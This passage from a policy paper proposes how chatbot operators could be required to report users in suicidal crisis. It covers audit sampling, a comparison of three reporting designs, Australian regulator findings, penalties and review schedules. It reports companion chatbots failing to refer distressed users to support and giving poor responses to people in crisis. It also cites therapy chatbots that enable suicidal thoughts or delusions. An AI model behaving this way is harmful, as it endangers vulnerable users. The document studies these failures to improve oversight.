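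Auditors could avoid this problem by reading the chats of randomly chosen unflagged users, but their estimate would be much less certain. Among 10,000 such users, they would find about four missed cases. The true total could then be anywhere from about 16,000 to 25,000, even if they knew the precision exactly.

The figures for referrals and poor responses include people the classifier missed. In this example, 90% of correctly flagged users saw a referral, but only 30% of missed users did, because they depended on the chatbot to mention a helpline in its reply. Weighting the two groups by size gives 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%. An operator that audited only flagged users would have reported 90%. The rate of poor responses was 6% for flagged users and 15% for missed ones, or about 8% overall, which means nearly 1,500 people in crisis got a poor response that week.

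The last two rows let readers see how much of the increase in flags came from a change of software. Flags rose by 28%, from 19,500 in the previous quarter to 25,000, but the old classifier would have flagged 20,000 this quarter, a rise of less than 3%.

### Three designs compared

A legislature could require a yearly referral count, as California does, or set up a system closer to disease surveillance. A third option is a tiered system that gives different information to the public, a regulator and researchers.

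| | Yearly referral count | Public-health model | Tiered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What operators provide | Number of referrals and a description of procedures | Quarterly estimates for each category, using common case definitions and an independent audit | A short public table each quarter, fuller confidential returns, and data for approved researchers |
| Who receives it | A state office or the public | A health agency, which publishes the figures | The public, a regulator and researchers |
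| Comparability | Poor | Good | Good, if every operator uses the same definitions |
| Burden | A few days' work a year | Regular audits and an agency able to run the system | The same audits, plus more detailed returns and applications from researchers |
| Privacy | Little added risk | Auditors read some chats | Auditors and researchers read some chats, and more data leaves the company |
| Resistance to gaming | Weak | Fairly strong | Strongest, because a regulator can question odd figures and researchers can check them |

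The yearly count is cheap and already law in four states, and a legislature that wants to test the idea could reasonably start there. But audits are affordable too, which makes the count's low cost less of an advantage. For each category, reading the chats of 1,000 flagged users every quarter, and of another 5,000 borderline users once a year to measure recall, would take about 1,500 hours a year at ten minutes a user. That is less than one full-time job, or about twice the hours if two clinicians read everything. A small app might struggle to pay for it, but a company with millions of users could.

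The public-health model makes companies' figures comparable and gives them to people who work on suicide prevention. It could also use data from outside the companies. JCOTS suggests that Virginia's behavioural health department collect data from local mental health agencies on crises associated with digital harms. If hospital and clinic reports rose while a company's figures stayed flat, officials would have reason to ask why. The model's weakness is that a health agency may know little about AI. JCOTS acknowledges that Virginia has no oversight agency with the technical expertise to implement an AI law.

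Australia has already tried something like the tiered model's confidential returns. Its eSafety Commissioner can order an online service to answer questions once or at regular intervals, and can publish a summary of the answers. In October 2025 it sent notices to four companion services, Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi. The following March it reported that most of them had failed to refer users who discussed suicide or self-harm to support (eSafety, 2026). If the services had reported only the number of referrals, a low count could equally have meant that few users were in distress.

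Some of these companies also changed their products. Nomi improved its detection of self-harm material, and Chai began redirecting some harmful prompts, according to eSafety. The notices may have contributed to these changes, but companion apps were also facing lawsuits and bad publicity at the time.

Under the tiered model, most of the information could stay confidential, as it has in the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry. A law could prevent this by specifying what the public table must contain and giving the regulator a deadline, perhaps six months, to publish a summary of the rest.

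For large operators, the best design is probably the tiered one with the public-health model's case definitions and audits. The public table could be as short as the filled-in example. The regulator would get the figures that are easy to misread, such as escalations and the number of times a chatbot brought up self-harm. Researchers could use the audit sample under strict confidentiality. The neutral data holder that participants discussed at the Partnership on AI workshop could store that sample, so researchers would not depend on each company's goodwill.

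Individual deaths and serious injuries would still need incident reports. British rules on medical devices are a useful model because the regulator publishes examples of what to report. MHRA's *Report on Adverse Event (AE) reporting in digital mental health technologies* (2025) lists therapy chatbots that enable suicidal thoughts or delusions among its examples. Clear examples are needed because even researchers often leave harm out. In one review of digital mental health tools, only 26% of the trials reported adverse events in their main results. But the British rules cover only products that count as medical devices, so they would miss most general-purpose chatbots.

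### Practical choices

The full duty should apply to services with at least a million weekly users in the country. A threshold based on revenue, like the $500 million in California's Adam's Law, leaves out popular companion apps that earn little. Very small services have too few cases to show informative trends. A service with 100,000 weekly users and a rate of 0.15% would have about 150 cases a week, and a rise to 180 could easily be chance. Smaller operators could publish their procedures and a yearly estimate, while outside testers check their responses with scripted conversations. The regulator should also be able to demand a full report from a small service that looks dangerous, since some of the riskiest companion apps may never reach a million users.

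Quarterly publication is frequent enough to show the effect of a new model without making companies rush the audit. Georgetown Law asks for safety data in real time. That makes sense for serious incidents but not for prevalence, because nobody could check the figures before they appeared. Auditors could measure precision every quarter and recall once a year, and repeat both whenever the company changes its classifier. Operators could report the deaths and suicide attempts they know about within 15 days, the deadline in Virginia's Senate bill.

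Clinicians, statisticians and people who have been through a crisis could write the definitions. Companies should not write them, though their engineers could advise without a vote. The group could start from the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which clinicians already use to distinguish a wish to be dead from a plan or an attempt. The scale structures a clinician's assessment of a patient, so the group would have to adapt it to what people type unprompted. States should share one set of definitions, as they do for measles. Partnership on AI lists contradictory rules across jurisdictions as one of the companies' difficulties, and fifty definitions of "suicidal intent" would also be useless to readers.

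In Colorado, where the attorney general can already require further measures, the office could adopt a definition that an expert group had written.

Penalties should apply to late, missing and knowingly false reports, but never to a high rate of users in crisis. If a company could be fined for reporting many such users, it would have an incentive to find fewer. Australia threatened the four companion services with fines of up to A$825,000 a day if they did not answer, according to AAP's *Crackdown to protect kids from AI induced self harm*. One of the two Virginia bills would have allowed up to $50,000 per violation per day, so a report a month late could cost about $1.5 million. That might deter most operators, though the largest could treat it as a minor expense. The regulator could also publish a list of overdue reports, which costs nothing and which well-known companies would find hard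 to ignore. A company that makes an honest mistake should publish a corrected report and keep the old version online.

The law should require a first review after one year, as JCOTS suggests for Virginia, to check whether operators understood the definitions and whether the figures were of good quality. One year is too short to judge whether reporting made chatbots safer. At a second review after three years, reviewers would have twelve quarterly reports and could drop any statistic that no regulator, clinician or researcher had used. They should also check whether people had become less willing to talk to chatbots about suicide. A survey could detect that, but the operators' figures might show only a fall in such conversations, which could be mistaken for an improvement.
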